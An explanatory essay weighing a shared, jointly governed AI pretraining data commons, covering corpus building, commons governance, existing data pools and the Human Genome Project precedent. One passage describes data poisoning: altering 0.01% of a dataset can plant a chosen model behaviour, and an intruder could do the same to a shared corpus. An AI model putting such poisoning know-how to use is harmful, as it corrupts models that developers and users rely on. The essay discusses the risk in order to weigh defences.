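# Would a jointly governed commons of AI pretraining data improve safety and ease the race between developers?

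## What a pretraining data commons is and what it is meant to fix

A pretraining data commons is a shared body of text that several AI developers jointly govern and use to train their models. Among the leading AI companies it remains a proposal. Each company gathers and cleans its own text, and most keep the details private. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of documents, called a corpus. According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, modern corpora contain trillions of tokens, and pretraining is the stage in which models learn the structure of language and gain broad knowledge about the world. Whoever chooses the documents therefore has a large influence on what a model knows.

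### Making a pretraining corpus

Most corpora begin with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, has crawled the web since 2007 and gives the results away to anyone. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report that one two-week crawl captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes before compression (a tebibyte is about 1,100 gigabytes). Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, estimates that the whole archive now holds about 10 petabytes.

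A saved web page consists largely of layout code, menus and scripts, so the next step is to extract the readable text. Common Crawl publishes the extracted text of each crawl. For August 2026, the compressed raw captures came to 84.78 tebibytes and the plain text to 5.84, about 7% as much. Many developers extract the text from the raw captures themselves, because a poor extractor loses tables and formulas or leaves menu items in the prose.

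Developers next remove duplicates. Much of the text on the web is repeated, with news agencies' stories appearing on hundreds of sites and licence texts on millions of pages. Exact copies are easy to find by computing a short fingerprint of each document and comparing the fingerprints. Finding near-copies takes more work, and usually involves comparing the overlapping word sequences that two documents share. A developer who skips this step pays to train on the same passage many times, and the model becomes more likely to reproduce it word for word.

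The next step is filtering, because much of the web is spam or, as Hall puts it, junk meant to fool Google's crawler. Simple rules discard pages that are too short or consist mostly of symbols, and small trained classifiers score the rest for quality or topic. Common Crawl now distributes quality and topic labels made by IBM alongside its pages, so users can pick out medical or educational material. The same tools can remove a topic as easily as select it, which is why people interested in safety care about this stage.

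In the last step, mixing, the developer decides what share of training each source will supply, and usually gives encyclopedias, books and code more weight than their size alone would justify. About 60% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. Hall, whose organisation Open Athena trains open models, writes that open models still take the vast majority of their pretraining text from the public archives, while the largest companies have apparently moved to their own crawlers.

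Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent, runs on tasks rather than documents. A task for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) needs an environment to act in, a stated goal, tools, and a grader that judges the result. Such tasks are far scarcer than documents. For SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, some 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 software projects yielded only 2,294 working tasks. According to Hall, frontier research has shifted towards post-training. A commons of documents could govern much of what models learn from reading, but it would not cover this stage, so each developer would still control how its models learn to act.

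### Open access, public goods, commons and consortia

People use the word "commons" for several different things, and what a shared corpus could do for safety depends on which meaning applies. Charlotte Hess, a librarian, and Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for her work on shared resources, tried to clear up the vocabulary in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003). They attribute much of the confusion to mixing up the nature of a good with the rules people make for it.

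A good is public by nature if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and it is difficult to keep people from using it, as with common knowledge. Open access describes the rules of use instead, and means that nobody has the right to keep anybody out. In a commons, the members of a defined group do have that right, along with a say in how they use and maintain what they share. The biologist Garrett Hardin blurred the distinction between open access and a commons in 1968 with his "tragedy of the commons", in which herders ruin a shared pasture by adding animals without limit. His pasture was open to everyone, so his argument applies to open access.

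Hess and Ostrom break ownership into five rights: access, extraction (taking something away), management, exclusion, and alienation (selling the rights to manage and exclude). Someone who downloads Common Crawl has access and extraction, and the foundation that maintains it decides the rest. This makes Common Crawl an open-access resource with a steward. In a commons, the users would also share in management and exclusion. They could agree to leave a category of documents out of the pool, and they could expel a member who broke the agreement.

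A private consortium is hard to distinguish from a commons. *Open Access and Information Commons* (2020) points out that both the economic theory of clubs and Ostrom's theory of the commons require a group to exclude outsiders, and Hess and Ostrom even count the modern corporation as a form of common property. The difference in practice is who has a say in the rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) highlights one of the eight principles that Ostrom drew from long-lived commons, which is that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. If five AI companies pooled their text under a private contract, they could change the rules among themselves, but nobody else affected would have a say, including the people who wrote the text. A commons meant to slow the race would have to include those companies, so it would need safeguards against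 becoming a club.

### Text does not run out, but upkeep does

Using a document, unlike catching a fish, leaves it available to others. Hess and Ostrom explain why by dividing information into ideas, artifacts and facilities. The ideas in a text can't be used up. The artifact that carries them, here a computer file, can serve any number of users at once. The facility that stores and distributes the files, such as a library or data archive, decays unless somebody keeps investing in it. Garrido-Merchán applies this to training data, arguing that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but that effort spent curating, documenting, hosting and legally defending it can't be used for anything else.

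Common Crawl's blog describes work beyond its regular crawls. The foundation has published a register of every legal request from publishers to opt out, tested a second channel for distributing its files, and rejected an accusation in *The Atlantic* that it lied to publishers. This work takes staff but doesn't make the archive larger, and the companies that train on the archive benefit whether or not they help to pay.

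That is free riding, and it is a more serious danger to a shared corpus than overuse. Members can also free ride on the work of drawing up rules and checking that others obey them, since both benefit everyone. Hess and Ostrom treat these as second and third dilemmas. Fishers, irrigators and forest users have solved all three in many places. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, left to further research whether the lessons carry over from small, homogeneous groups to something as large as a knowledge commons.

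### Who proposes a data commons, and why

The fullest proposal for governing AI datasets in this way comes from Open Future, a European think tank. In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, Tarkowski and Warso (2024) set out six principles: share as much as possible within necessary limits, document the data, respect the choices of the people behind it, protect the commons from extraction, maintain quality, and entrust the commons to institutions in which the affected communities take part. They start from what they call the paradox of open, which is that free sharing without safeguards can favour whoever already has the most computing power and customers. A later Open Future white paper (2025) recommends moving from open data towards data commons, whose legal form could be a trust or a cooperative, among others.

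Other proposals differ in what they would share. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) explores a shared collection of digitised books, so that developers would not each have to acquire and scan their own, and deliberately leaves the form of governance open. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) call for a national public trust that would scrape the internet and license the resulting data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. In Project Tapestry, a consortium that the non-profit AI Alliance leads and that Common Crawl joined in July 2026, partners work on a shared model while each keeps control of its own data. The AI Alliance reports that in the first trial, four sites in three countries trained models together by exchanging only the models' weights, not training data. This approach suits national control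 over data, but it does not give the partners a common corpus that they could inspect or filter together.

These advocates share a concern with access, fairness and concentrated power, or in Tapestry's case with sovereignty, and they say little about catastrophic risk. Chan and colleagues come closest to addressing it. They would have the trust set aside data that poses safety risks, and they observe that developers have an incentive to cut corners on safety to win market share, but the second point appears under "other benefits", after the main argument about power. The safety case for a commons therefore has to draw on passing remarks, and it has had less scrutiny than the fairness case.

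### The claims for and against

Race dynamics are the competitive pressure that leads developers to accept more risk than they would if their rivals also held back. A company that delays a model for three months of extra testing bears all the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Each company therefore has reason to cut the testing short, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did the extra testing.

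Supporters can argue that a commons would filter hazardous content better than developers do alone. Such content is text that could help a model or its user cause serious harm, such as detailed knowledge about biological weapons. Deciding what counts as hazardous takes scarce expertise, and a steward could hire the experts once for everybody. Chan and colleagues propose that a panel from many disciplines make these decisions and record its reasons. They also note that developers need examples of harmful material to build safety filters, so the steward would have to store what it removes.

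Proponents also claim that a commons would make provenance traceable, with a record of where each document came from, on what terms, and what was done to it. Tarkowski and Warso found in 2024 that companies were releasing major commercial models without even basic information of this kind. A single corpus would need only one record, and a person who wanted their writing removed could apply to one body instead of tracking down every developer that had scraped it.

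The same arrangement would also make tests more reliable. If a test's questions are already in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Outsiders often cannot check for this because the test sets are public but the training corpora are private. A steward that controlled the corpus could remove the questions, and Chan and colleagues suggest that it also hold important tests in reserve, including tests of truthfulness and power-seeking.

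The boldest claim is that a commons would reduce competitive pressure. A developer who removes dual-use text, which can serve both good and harmful ends, may end up with a weaker model than a rival who keeps it. If all developers train on the same filtered corpus, none of them falls behind by removing that text. This works only if members do not secretly add it back from their own crawls. Chan and colleagues devote much of their paper to catching such cheating and concede that the methods they describe are unproven and costly. On present evidence, filtering, provenance and clean tests look achievable with modest cooperation, but easing the race depends on a degree of verification that nobody has yet demonstrated.

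Opponents can make a strong reply that every member would inherit the faults of a shared corpus. If a filter wrongly deleted half of the virology material, every member would lose it. A shared corpus would also give attackers a single target. In data poisoning, someone plants documents in training data to change how a model behaves. Chan and colleagues cite an image-captioning experiment in which altering 0.01% of the dataset was enough to make a model give a chosen caption for a chosen picture. They hoped to use this weakness to plant secret signatures that would reveal who had trained on the trust's data, but an intruder could plant data in the same way. Hess and Ostrom similarly observed that academic journals were safer as printed copies spread across many libraries than they are as digital files held by one publisher.

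Another objection is that one body would decide what information models are trained on. Chan and colleagues take this risk to their own scheme seriously, warning that companies might lobby or corrupt the trustees, and that a government might force the trustees to suppress politically inconvenient facts. Today, a reader who distrusts one company's model can consult another's, but this would be a weaker check if both were trained on the same approved documents.

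Finally, cheaper data may bring more developers into the race. Creative Commons hopes a data commons will spare newcomers the cost of assembling a corpus. That is the usual argument for a commons, but it weakens the safety case for one. The effect on the leading companies depends on what else holds newcomers back. Chan and colleagues expected shortages of money, computing power and talent to keep open-source developers behind those companies for the foreseeable future. If that continues, a free corpus would mostly add developers who trail the leaders, though those close behind can still push the leaders to hurry.

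## Deciding what to pool and who would join

The founders of a commons would first have to decide what to pool. They could share a raw crawl, a finished corpus, or filtering tools and an exclusion list, a shared record of documents that members agree not to train on. They could also pool no text and run only a registry of fingerprints and records. The choice affects who joins, because a developer that already has plenty of text has little reason to reveal its methods in exchange for more.

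### Four things that members could pool

| What members pool | Cost | What members reveal | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | Up to a few million dollars a year, plus legal duties | Very little | A dated copy of each page, but no removal of anything |
| Finished corpus | Tens of millions of dollars if members buy text | Sources, filters and mixing | Removal of hazardous text and test questions, and one provenance record, for the pooled text only |
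| Filtering tools and exclusion list | Expert time, plus each member's own computing | Little about their text, though the list can lead a reader to dangerous documents | Removal of hazardous text and test questions, including from private text, if members use the tools |
| Registry | Low for a pilot, unknown at web scale | Which documents a member holds, unless the steward keeps entries secret | Provenance, opt-outs and checks for test questions, but no removal |

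Crawling is cheap by the standards of AI. Card's *Financing Common Crawl* uses tax filings to show that Common Crawl received about $4 million from its founder's foundation between 2007 and 2022, $155,000 from Microsoft, and no other contributions. A single training run can cost far more than that. Common Crawl still spent only $600,149 in 2023, according to Cause IQ's summary of its tax filings, *Commoncrawl Foundation*. Its spending has probably risen since, because its director later put the running costs at "millions of dollars", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

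Legal duties add to the cost. European data-protection law puts most of them on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a version for public consultation, several organisations that build a training dataset may count as joint controllers, depending on the facts. Members who planned a crawl together could therefore share responsibility for it. The guidelines also advise controllers to set precise criteria for what they collect and to leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping.

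Developers who pooled raw web crawls would give away few secrets, since their rivals can visit the same pages, but the safety benefit would be small too. A raw crawl contains whatever dangerous text was online when it was collected, and removing a page later is hard. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) explains that the foundation can't edit its archive files after release without breaking their integrity. It instead leaves the page out of later crawls and hides it in its search tools, but anyone who has the old files still has the text.

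A finished corpus costs more and reveals more. The best evidence comes from South Korea, where in August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national AI models and planned to eliminate one every six months. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports a data budget of 10 billion won to buy data jointly for all five, 20 billion for broadcast video, and 2.8 billion for each team to build its own datasets. The total was 44 billion won, or roughly $30 million. In return, the teams had to open at least half of the data they obtained with public money.

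In August 2026 the government released 29 of the teams' datasets, totalling 1.56 trillion tokens. According to Financial News' *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026), four teams released everything that passed the quality checks. The fifth, LG AI Research, chose what to release while meeting the 50% minimum. A ministry official said the data "contain the AI training strategies of the elite teams", which is why a company would normally keep such data private. Public money and a binding condition got rivals to share during a contest, though only after the first round had ended. Two public bodies checked the datasets for personal information and harmful content, but this also happened after that round, too late to affect the models the teams had submitted for it.

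Pooling filtering tools and an exclusion list would leave each member's corpus private. This would mainly require experts' time to define what to remove and keep the definition current. Each member would run the tools on its own text, including pages from its own crawler and licensed books, which would never enter a shared corpus. But rivals could not see whether a member had run them.

The list itself also needs protection. A list of web addresses would show anyone who wants dangerous material where to find it. Fingerprints are safer, because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into a document. Still, a developer with a large crawl could find the listed pages it holds by computing the fingerprint of every page and looking for matches, just as an honest member would do to delete them. The tools would also have to recognise near-copies, which exact fingerprints miss.

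A registry requires the least of its members, and a working example exists. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* describes CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot in which five organisations registered almost 6.5 million public-domain and openly licensed works in 18 months. The registry identifies each work by a code that anyone can compute from the file, and pairs the code with a signed, dated statement of the work's legal status. Because the code is computed from the content, separate databases can match their records without a central office assigning numbers.

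A registry for AI training would have to be much larger than CommonsDB, since Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl alone has about 330 times as many pages as CommonsDB has works. The registry would also have to record which documents each developer used, so a rival that holds the same document could compute its code and see who trained on it. A steward could keep the entries confidential and answer only narrow questions, such as whether a given test question appears in a member's data.

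### Who is short of text

Hall reports that the largest companies now seem to run their own crawlers, while open models still depend on the public archives. He cites a report from the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of all crawler traffic now serves AI. He names NVIDIA's Nemotron and his own organisation's models as dependent on the archives, and argues that truly open language models cannot exist without continued access to them. Hall has an interest in saying so, but the dependence is easy to confirm because these developers publish where their data comes from.

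The developers furthest behind would therefore benefit most from a pooled crawl. A company that already has a good crawler would gain only a few pages and would lose an advantage over developers without one.

Even a company with all the text it wants may be short of tasks for post-training. Hall explains that developers can't collect tasks the way Common Crawl collects web pages, because most human work leaves no record from which to rebuild a task. Software is the main exception, because programmers save every version of their code and write tests for it, but even there Hall compares building tasks to manufacturing.

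Even the few tasks that made it into SWE-bench, the programming test, were often faulty. OpenAI later hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of them, and the developers flagged more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other faults. OpenAI kept 500, but a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken. A shared supply of good tasks would be valuable to every developer, but that value also gives developers who already have good tasks a reason not to share them.

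A model's ability depends heavily on its pretraining data, because post-training starts from a pretrained model and would have almost nothing to build on without one. The difference between two rivals' models may depend less on that data. Prime Intellect, a company that works on post-training, writes that "the hard part isn't pretraining anymore" and that the difficulty lies in turning a base model into a reliable agent. Neither Prime Intellect nor Hall measures how much ability comes from each stage, and both work in the field they describe. If they are right, leading developers would lose less by sharing text than they would have in 2020. But sharing would also have a limited effect on the race, because the developers would still compete over tasks.

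### What shared quality curation is worth

One reason to pool a finished corpus is that good filtering is laborious, and members could do it once for everybody. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how long that work stays useful as computing power grows. They judged a dataset D by the lowest loss that any model could reach after training on it, at any cost:

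L*(D) = min ℓ(A(D, M, N))

Here A is the training procedure, M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training steps, and the minimum is taken over M and N. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts a set of test documents. These came from three collections of fairly clean text, so raw web pages did not have the advantage of resembling the test documents.

The main experiment used a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it. A filter for English kept 28.2% of the tokens, one that removed repetitive text kept 45.3%, and one that required common English words kept 50.4%. A recipe modelled on RefinedWeb, an existing web corpus, combined these rules with similar ones and kept 13%. The strictest recipe, DCLM-Baseline, also removed duplicates and applied a quality classifier, and kept 2.1%.

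The models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The smallest did worse on the unfiltered sample than on the first four filtered versions, with no sign that more training would help. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on all five filtered versions, given enough computing power for long training with repeated passes over the same text. DCLM-Baseline had only about 14 million tokens left to learn from, which might have put it at a disadvantage, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results when the researchers raised that to 100 million.

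Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both made small models worse. But a model with 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better with most of the shuffled pages than without them. They suggest that "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a shuffled page, so a large enough model can learn that they are connected.

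A simplified mathematical model in the paper offers an explanation. It treats the text as a mixture of unrelated prediction tasks and the language model as a matrix of rank r, a rough stand-in for size. If the mixture has ρ independent components, with strengths σ₁ to σ_ρ in descending order, the avoidable error is σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²_ρ. That sum is zero once r reaches ρ. Learning junk text therefore leaves a small model with less capacity for useful text, but a large enough model can learn both.

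A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the web, so the researchers repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using only the RefinedWeb recipe for the filtered text. Larger samples needed more training before the unfiltered text gave better results than the filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this crossover came after about one pass through the smallest sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Two ways of extending the trend to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens both put the crossover near 10³⁰ operations.

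The paper puts the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Its projection also extrapolates from results on 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. It leaves out post-training and newer model designs, and the pool dates from before 2023, when the web held less AI-generated text. The direction of the result is well supported at small scale, but when it would matter to a leading developer is a guess.

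Shared quality curation is still worth having for now. It helps developers with little computing power most and should matter less as compute budgets grow, which is another reason to expect the leading developers to be lukewarm. No single quality threshold would suit every member, because a small developer does best with strict filtering and a large one with loose filtering. A steward could avoid disputes over the threshold by giving each document a quality score and letting members choose their own cut-off.

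The study offers little evidence about removing hazardous content. A quality filter is meant to make a model better at predicting text in general, while a safety filter removes documents because a model would learn from them, and succeeds if the model ends up worse at one narrow subject. That change would hardly affect average loss. A member could therefore consistently accept a binding exclusion list and refuse every shared quality filter. Testing whether safety filters work requires experiments on hazardous text itself, but the results from shuffled pages are relevant to their design. If large models can learn from scrambled documents, leaving fragments of a dangerous text in the corpus may be more harmful than it looks.

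### Who already pools data

Most existing data commons were created for purposes other than advancing AI. The GovLab's *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025) catalogues 60 of them, from language archives to collections of cancer scans. About a third concern culture, language and knowledge. Technical communities created only 13 specifically to advance AI. The GovLab searched in English, so it probably missed efforts such as the corpus alliance that the Shanghai AI Laboratory formed with Chinese media organisations and other partners in 2023.

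Open developers have also built finished corpora together. The French start-up Pleias coordinated the creation of one from public-domain and openly licensed material, with help from France's culture ministry and several AI groups. The corpus held 180 billion words of English and 110 billion of French at its launch, according to Open Future's *Common Corpus* (2024). Anyone can use it, so in Hess and Ostrom's terms it is closer to open access than to a commons.

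Europe's current effort targets the raw crawl. On 6 October 2026, six organisations meeting in Berlin agreed a declaration called Web Data for European Public AI, and eighteen more have since signed it. It calls on European governments and EU institutions to treat web crawls, archives and indexes as public infrastructure, much like satellite navigation, according to *Europe’s AI runs on web data it does not control* (Masanès, 2026), written on behalf of one of the signatories. The stated aim is to end Europe's reliance on data infrastructure that outsiders govern and fund. Other signatories include the open-model projects Apertus, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, the image-model company Black Forest Labs, and Pleias. Common Crawl supports the declaration as an observer. Signing creates no financial or legal obligation.

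Some of that infrastructure exists. Fourteen European research institutions, including the physics laboratory CERN, opened a pilot of a shared web index in June 2025, according to RWTH Aachen's *Europe's Answer to Search Engine Monopolies* (2025). Notebookcheck reported that the pilot held almost one petabyte and was eventually meant to reach ten, about the size Hall gives for Common Crawl's whole archive. The EU-funded project ended in April 2026, but most of the partners have kept the index running, according to OpenWebSearch.eu's *Remaining active*. On governance, Open Future's *Sovereign Data Commons and Public Data Infrastructure* (2026) goes further than the declaration's request for public infrastructure. It proposes long-term storage for cultural, scientific and administrative data that the contributing institutions would govern together.

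The nearest thing to a club of AI companies is the Nemotron Coalition, which the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in March 2026. Its first members included Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its first project is a base model developed jointly by Mistral and NVIDIA. NVIDIA (2026) says that members will contribute data and tests to support the model's post-training, so most of what they pool is not pretraining data. In December NVIDIA announced that the first model in the resulting family would appear in early 2027. The coalition shows that competitors will combine some data when one company supplies the computing power and they all get the model. However, NVIDIA presents it as a way to accelerate progress rather than to slow the race between developers.

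Common Crawl is still the nearest thing the leading developers have to a shared corpus. beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work* quotes *The Atlantic*'s finding that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have all trained on it. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the foundation $250,000 in 2023. Common Crawl describes donations from AI companies as a small fraction of its operating needs, although those two gifts equal about 39% of its revenue for that year. It also says that no donor has any control over what it collects, publishes or removes. The leading companies have thus used the same pool and helped pay for it without jointly setting any rules, and each filters the text in private.

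Founders who want the leading developers as members would do better to offer them an exclusion list and a confidential registry than a corpus. Both can cover the private text those developers now rely on without requiring them to hand it over. Open developers are willing to use a finished corpus, and Tarkowski argues in *A data pathway to building public AI* that they should be its main users. Otherwise, he warns, shared data will mostly benefit large companies already able to exploit it, unless the steward restricts access so heavily that the public gains little. A commons could offer the corpus to those who need text and still require every member to apply the exclusion list, including those who never download any of the corpus.

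## What shared genome archives show about rivals pooling data

Biologists have shared DNA sequences with their rivals since the 1980s, and they have tried most of the arrangements that a text commons could use. Some archives let anyone download everything, others admit only approved researchers, and one binds its users by contract. Geneticists also pooled data during the race to sequence the human genome, so their experience helps show whether sharing eases competition.

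### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Governments and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for most of it, and laboratories in six countries did the work. Human genetics was a secretive field at the time. Researchers hunting for disease genes often kept data from competitors even after publication, and the project's American funders let the laboratories they supported withhold data for up to six months.

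*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the change to two biologists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had worked on the genome of a nematode worm. Worm researchers shared unfinished results to catch errors early and avoid repeating each other's work. In February 1996, Sulston and Waterston proposed the same practice for human DNA at a meeting of about 50 scientists and officials in Bermuda.

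The wording they agreed is milder than the 24-hour rule people remember. The *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting*, from the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international body of geneticists, covers all human sequence from centres funded for large-scale sequencing. Those centres were to place it in the public domain, release assemblies (stretches pieced together from shorter readings) as soon as possible, and send finished, annotated sequence to the public databases immediately. Automatic daily release of assemblies longer than 1,000 bases was expected only "in some centres". The 1997 meeting raised the threshold to 2,000 bases, and some centres were then still releasing data only once a quarter.

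The meetings also divided up the work. Centres told HUGO which regions they intended to sequence. From 1997 a claim lasted a year at most, and a centre could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before. The 1997 meeting set a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases for most sequence. It also endorsed a trial in which centres would exchange raw data, reassemble it and look for discrepancies. Each dataset would go to two centres, in the hope that they would compete to find mistakes.

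Most of the people in the room had no authority to bind their governments, but the funders could enforce rapid release. The Wellcome Trust and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, and in 1996 both wrote rapid release into their grants. NIH could not forbid patents, because a 1980 American law lets grant recipients patent their inventions. But publishing a raw sequence made it much harder for anyone to patent a gene whose function nobody yet knew. Peer pressure helped too. One laboratory director called it "punishment by public humiliation", and Waterston recalled that unreleased data did not count towards the shared genome.

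Germany was the hardest case. Its research ministry let scientists keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave a group of drug companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 the heads of the two American programmes wrote that a country with such restrictions was, by definition, not taking part in the project. The leader of the German sequencing consortium also threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had lifted the restriction for the sequencing laboratories. It later said it could trace no patents to the policy. Japan also received a stern letter, and complied by quietly dropping its own rules in practice.

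The best objection was about quality. The geneticist Maynard Olson, who boycotted the first meeting, argued that a laboratory needs more than a day to find out whether its machines are working. The project responded by labeling unfinished sequence and storing it apart from finished sequence. The steward of a text corpus could likewise release a crawl quickly, with a warning, and release a screened snapshot later.

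### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the whole genome within three years. He had attended at least part of the first Bermuda meeting and disliked daily release. Celera would break the genome into random fragments and have computers reassemble them from their overlaps, skipping the slow mapping stage of the public project. It planned to sell subscriptions to its data and patent a limited number of genes. It promised to release data quarterly but was not bound to do so.

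The public project responded by speeding up. It moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003, added a rough draft due in 2001, concentrated the work in five centres and bought the same new machines as Celera. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding. The draft covered 94% of the genome and left more gaps than the original plan allowed. Both sides published in February 2001. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that many observers attribute the acceleration to Celera's entry.

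There is no sign that open release slowed this race. Celera entered two years after the Bermuda meeting and used the public data while restricting its own. The public sequence was open access, so nobody could exclude Celera or ask for anything in return. Sharing may even have sped up the race by saving Celera some of the work. We can't tell from one case what would have happened if the public laboratories had kept their data private.

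Open release made Celera's exclusive hold on its gene data temporary. By 2001 everyone knew that the public project would sequence all of Celera's genes again by 2003, so Celera was selling earlier access. Drug companies still paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for it, and Venter said three of them "didn't want to wait for it". A shared corpus could similarly reduce the reward for having the best text without removing the reward for being first.

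Daily data release also helped the public project justify continuing when a private competitor, Celera, was moving faster. In June 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked whether the private effort had made the public one redundant. Francis Collins, who led the NIH programme, replied that Celera might change its mind about releasing data if its business or shareholders required it, and that the public project's daily release was a stronger guarantee. Maxson Jones and colleagues credit this argument with helping the project survive. They also report that, even with shared principles and committed funders in place, officials at the US Department of Energy, the project's other American funder, considered a separate deal with Celera in 1998. The deal fell through when the Wellcome Trust found out.

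The race put pressure on quality, but the public project could publish a draft with gaps and fill them over the next two years. An AI developer that skips a safety test and releases its model may not be able to prevent the harm later.

### What restricted access cost later research

Williams used the contest to measure how Celera's restrictions affected later research. Her data cover 27,882 genes, of which Celera was the first to sequence 1,682. Celera controlled those genes by contract from 2001 until the public project sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003. Academics could view the data and use it free of charge for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to use it commercially had to negotiate a licence.

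In her simplest analysis, Williams compared Celera's genes with the other genes first sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications linking them to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for the others, and about 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%. This comparison overstates the effect, because part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical value. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the differences shrank to between 20% and 30% of the average for all genes.

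She then compared each gene with itself over time:

y(g,t) = α + δ(g) + γ(t) + β·C(g,t) + ε(g,t)

In this equation, y is the amount of research on gene g in year t, and C is 1 while only Celera has sequenced the gene and 0 once the sequence is public. The term δ accounts for lasting differences between genes, such as medical importance, and γ accounts for changes that affect all genes in a given year, such as research budgets. The constant is α, the unexplained remainder is ε, and β is the effect of Celera's control. A gene under Celera's terms had 0.11 fewer publications a year, about 45% of the average. The probability that scientists had found at least a tentative link between the gene and a trait was 8.3 percentage points lower, or about 22%.

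The last test used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications about a gene did not significantly predict the year of its release. New papers on the later group soon appeared at the same rate as papers on the earlier group, but total knowledge about the later group remained lower through the end of the data. Williams could not reject a model in which a year of research is permanently lost for one more year of restriction.

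Her estimates take Celera's entry as given. If the company's arrival brought forward the sequencing of the whole genome by a year or two, all the later research also came sooner. That gain could outweigh the loss on 1,682 genes, but she does not try to decide whether it did.

The result supports openness in biology, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to slow an AI race, because the follow-on work that an open corpus encourages would include more capable models from more developers. It also suggests that restricting hazardous text could help. Celera's control was brief and full of exceptions, yet it reduced use considerably, so modest obstacles might keep many developers from training on dangerous material. However, the researchers in this study could switch to another gene, while somebody determined to build a weapon would try harder to get the restricted text.

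### One archive under three governments

The public sequences went into databases that geneticists still use. The founding partners of the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration are GenBank at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, the European Nucleotide Archive near Cambridge, England, and the DNA Data Bank of Japan in Mishima. A scientist submits a sequence to one of them, and the partners exchange records daily. All three offer the shared records free and without restrictions on use. According to *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration*, they were handling 2,400 trillion bases in 2015.

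Each partner has its own host institution, staff and software. An informal agreement held them together for decades, and in 2023 they signed a written one. It set up an executive committee for strategy and an implementation committee for policies and procedures. Kodama, O'Cathail and colleagues explain in *The INSDC specifications* (2026) that the partners had sometimes applied their standards differently, which confused users and would have made it hard for a new member to join.

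The implementation committee therefore divided the archive's contents into ten types, such as samples, raw readings and assembled sequences. For each type, a small group with two representatives from each partner drafted minimum requirements, and a joint meeting voted to accept the draft or send it back. No partner may now accept a record that does not meet these requirements. Each partner decides how to build the checks into its own systems and may add stricter checks if it announces them.

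A text commons could copy this division between common rules and separate hosts. If three institutions in different countries each held every snapshot, no single budget cut or court order would close the archive. But three copies do not provide three independent checks, because a faulty record that passes at one site soon reaches the other two, and all three must then act to withdraw it. Cooperation has also been easier for the genome archives because the partners are public institutes with no products to protect from each other. They relied on goodwill for four decades before writing anything down, and AI developers could not count on doing the same.

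### Controlled access and its limits

Genomes linked to people's medical histories are unsuitable for open release. NIH keeps much data of this kind in dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (a phenotype is an observable trait, such as a disease). The submitting institution certifies that the data is appropriate to share. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), a scientist who wants access applies jointly with their institution, and an NIH data access committee reviews the request. Approved users agree to limits on how they use the data and who may see it.

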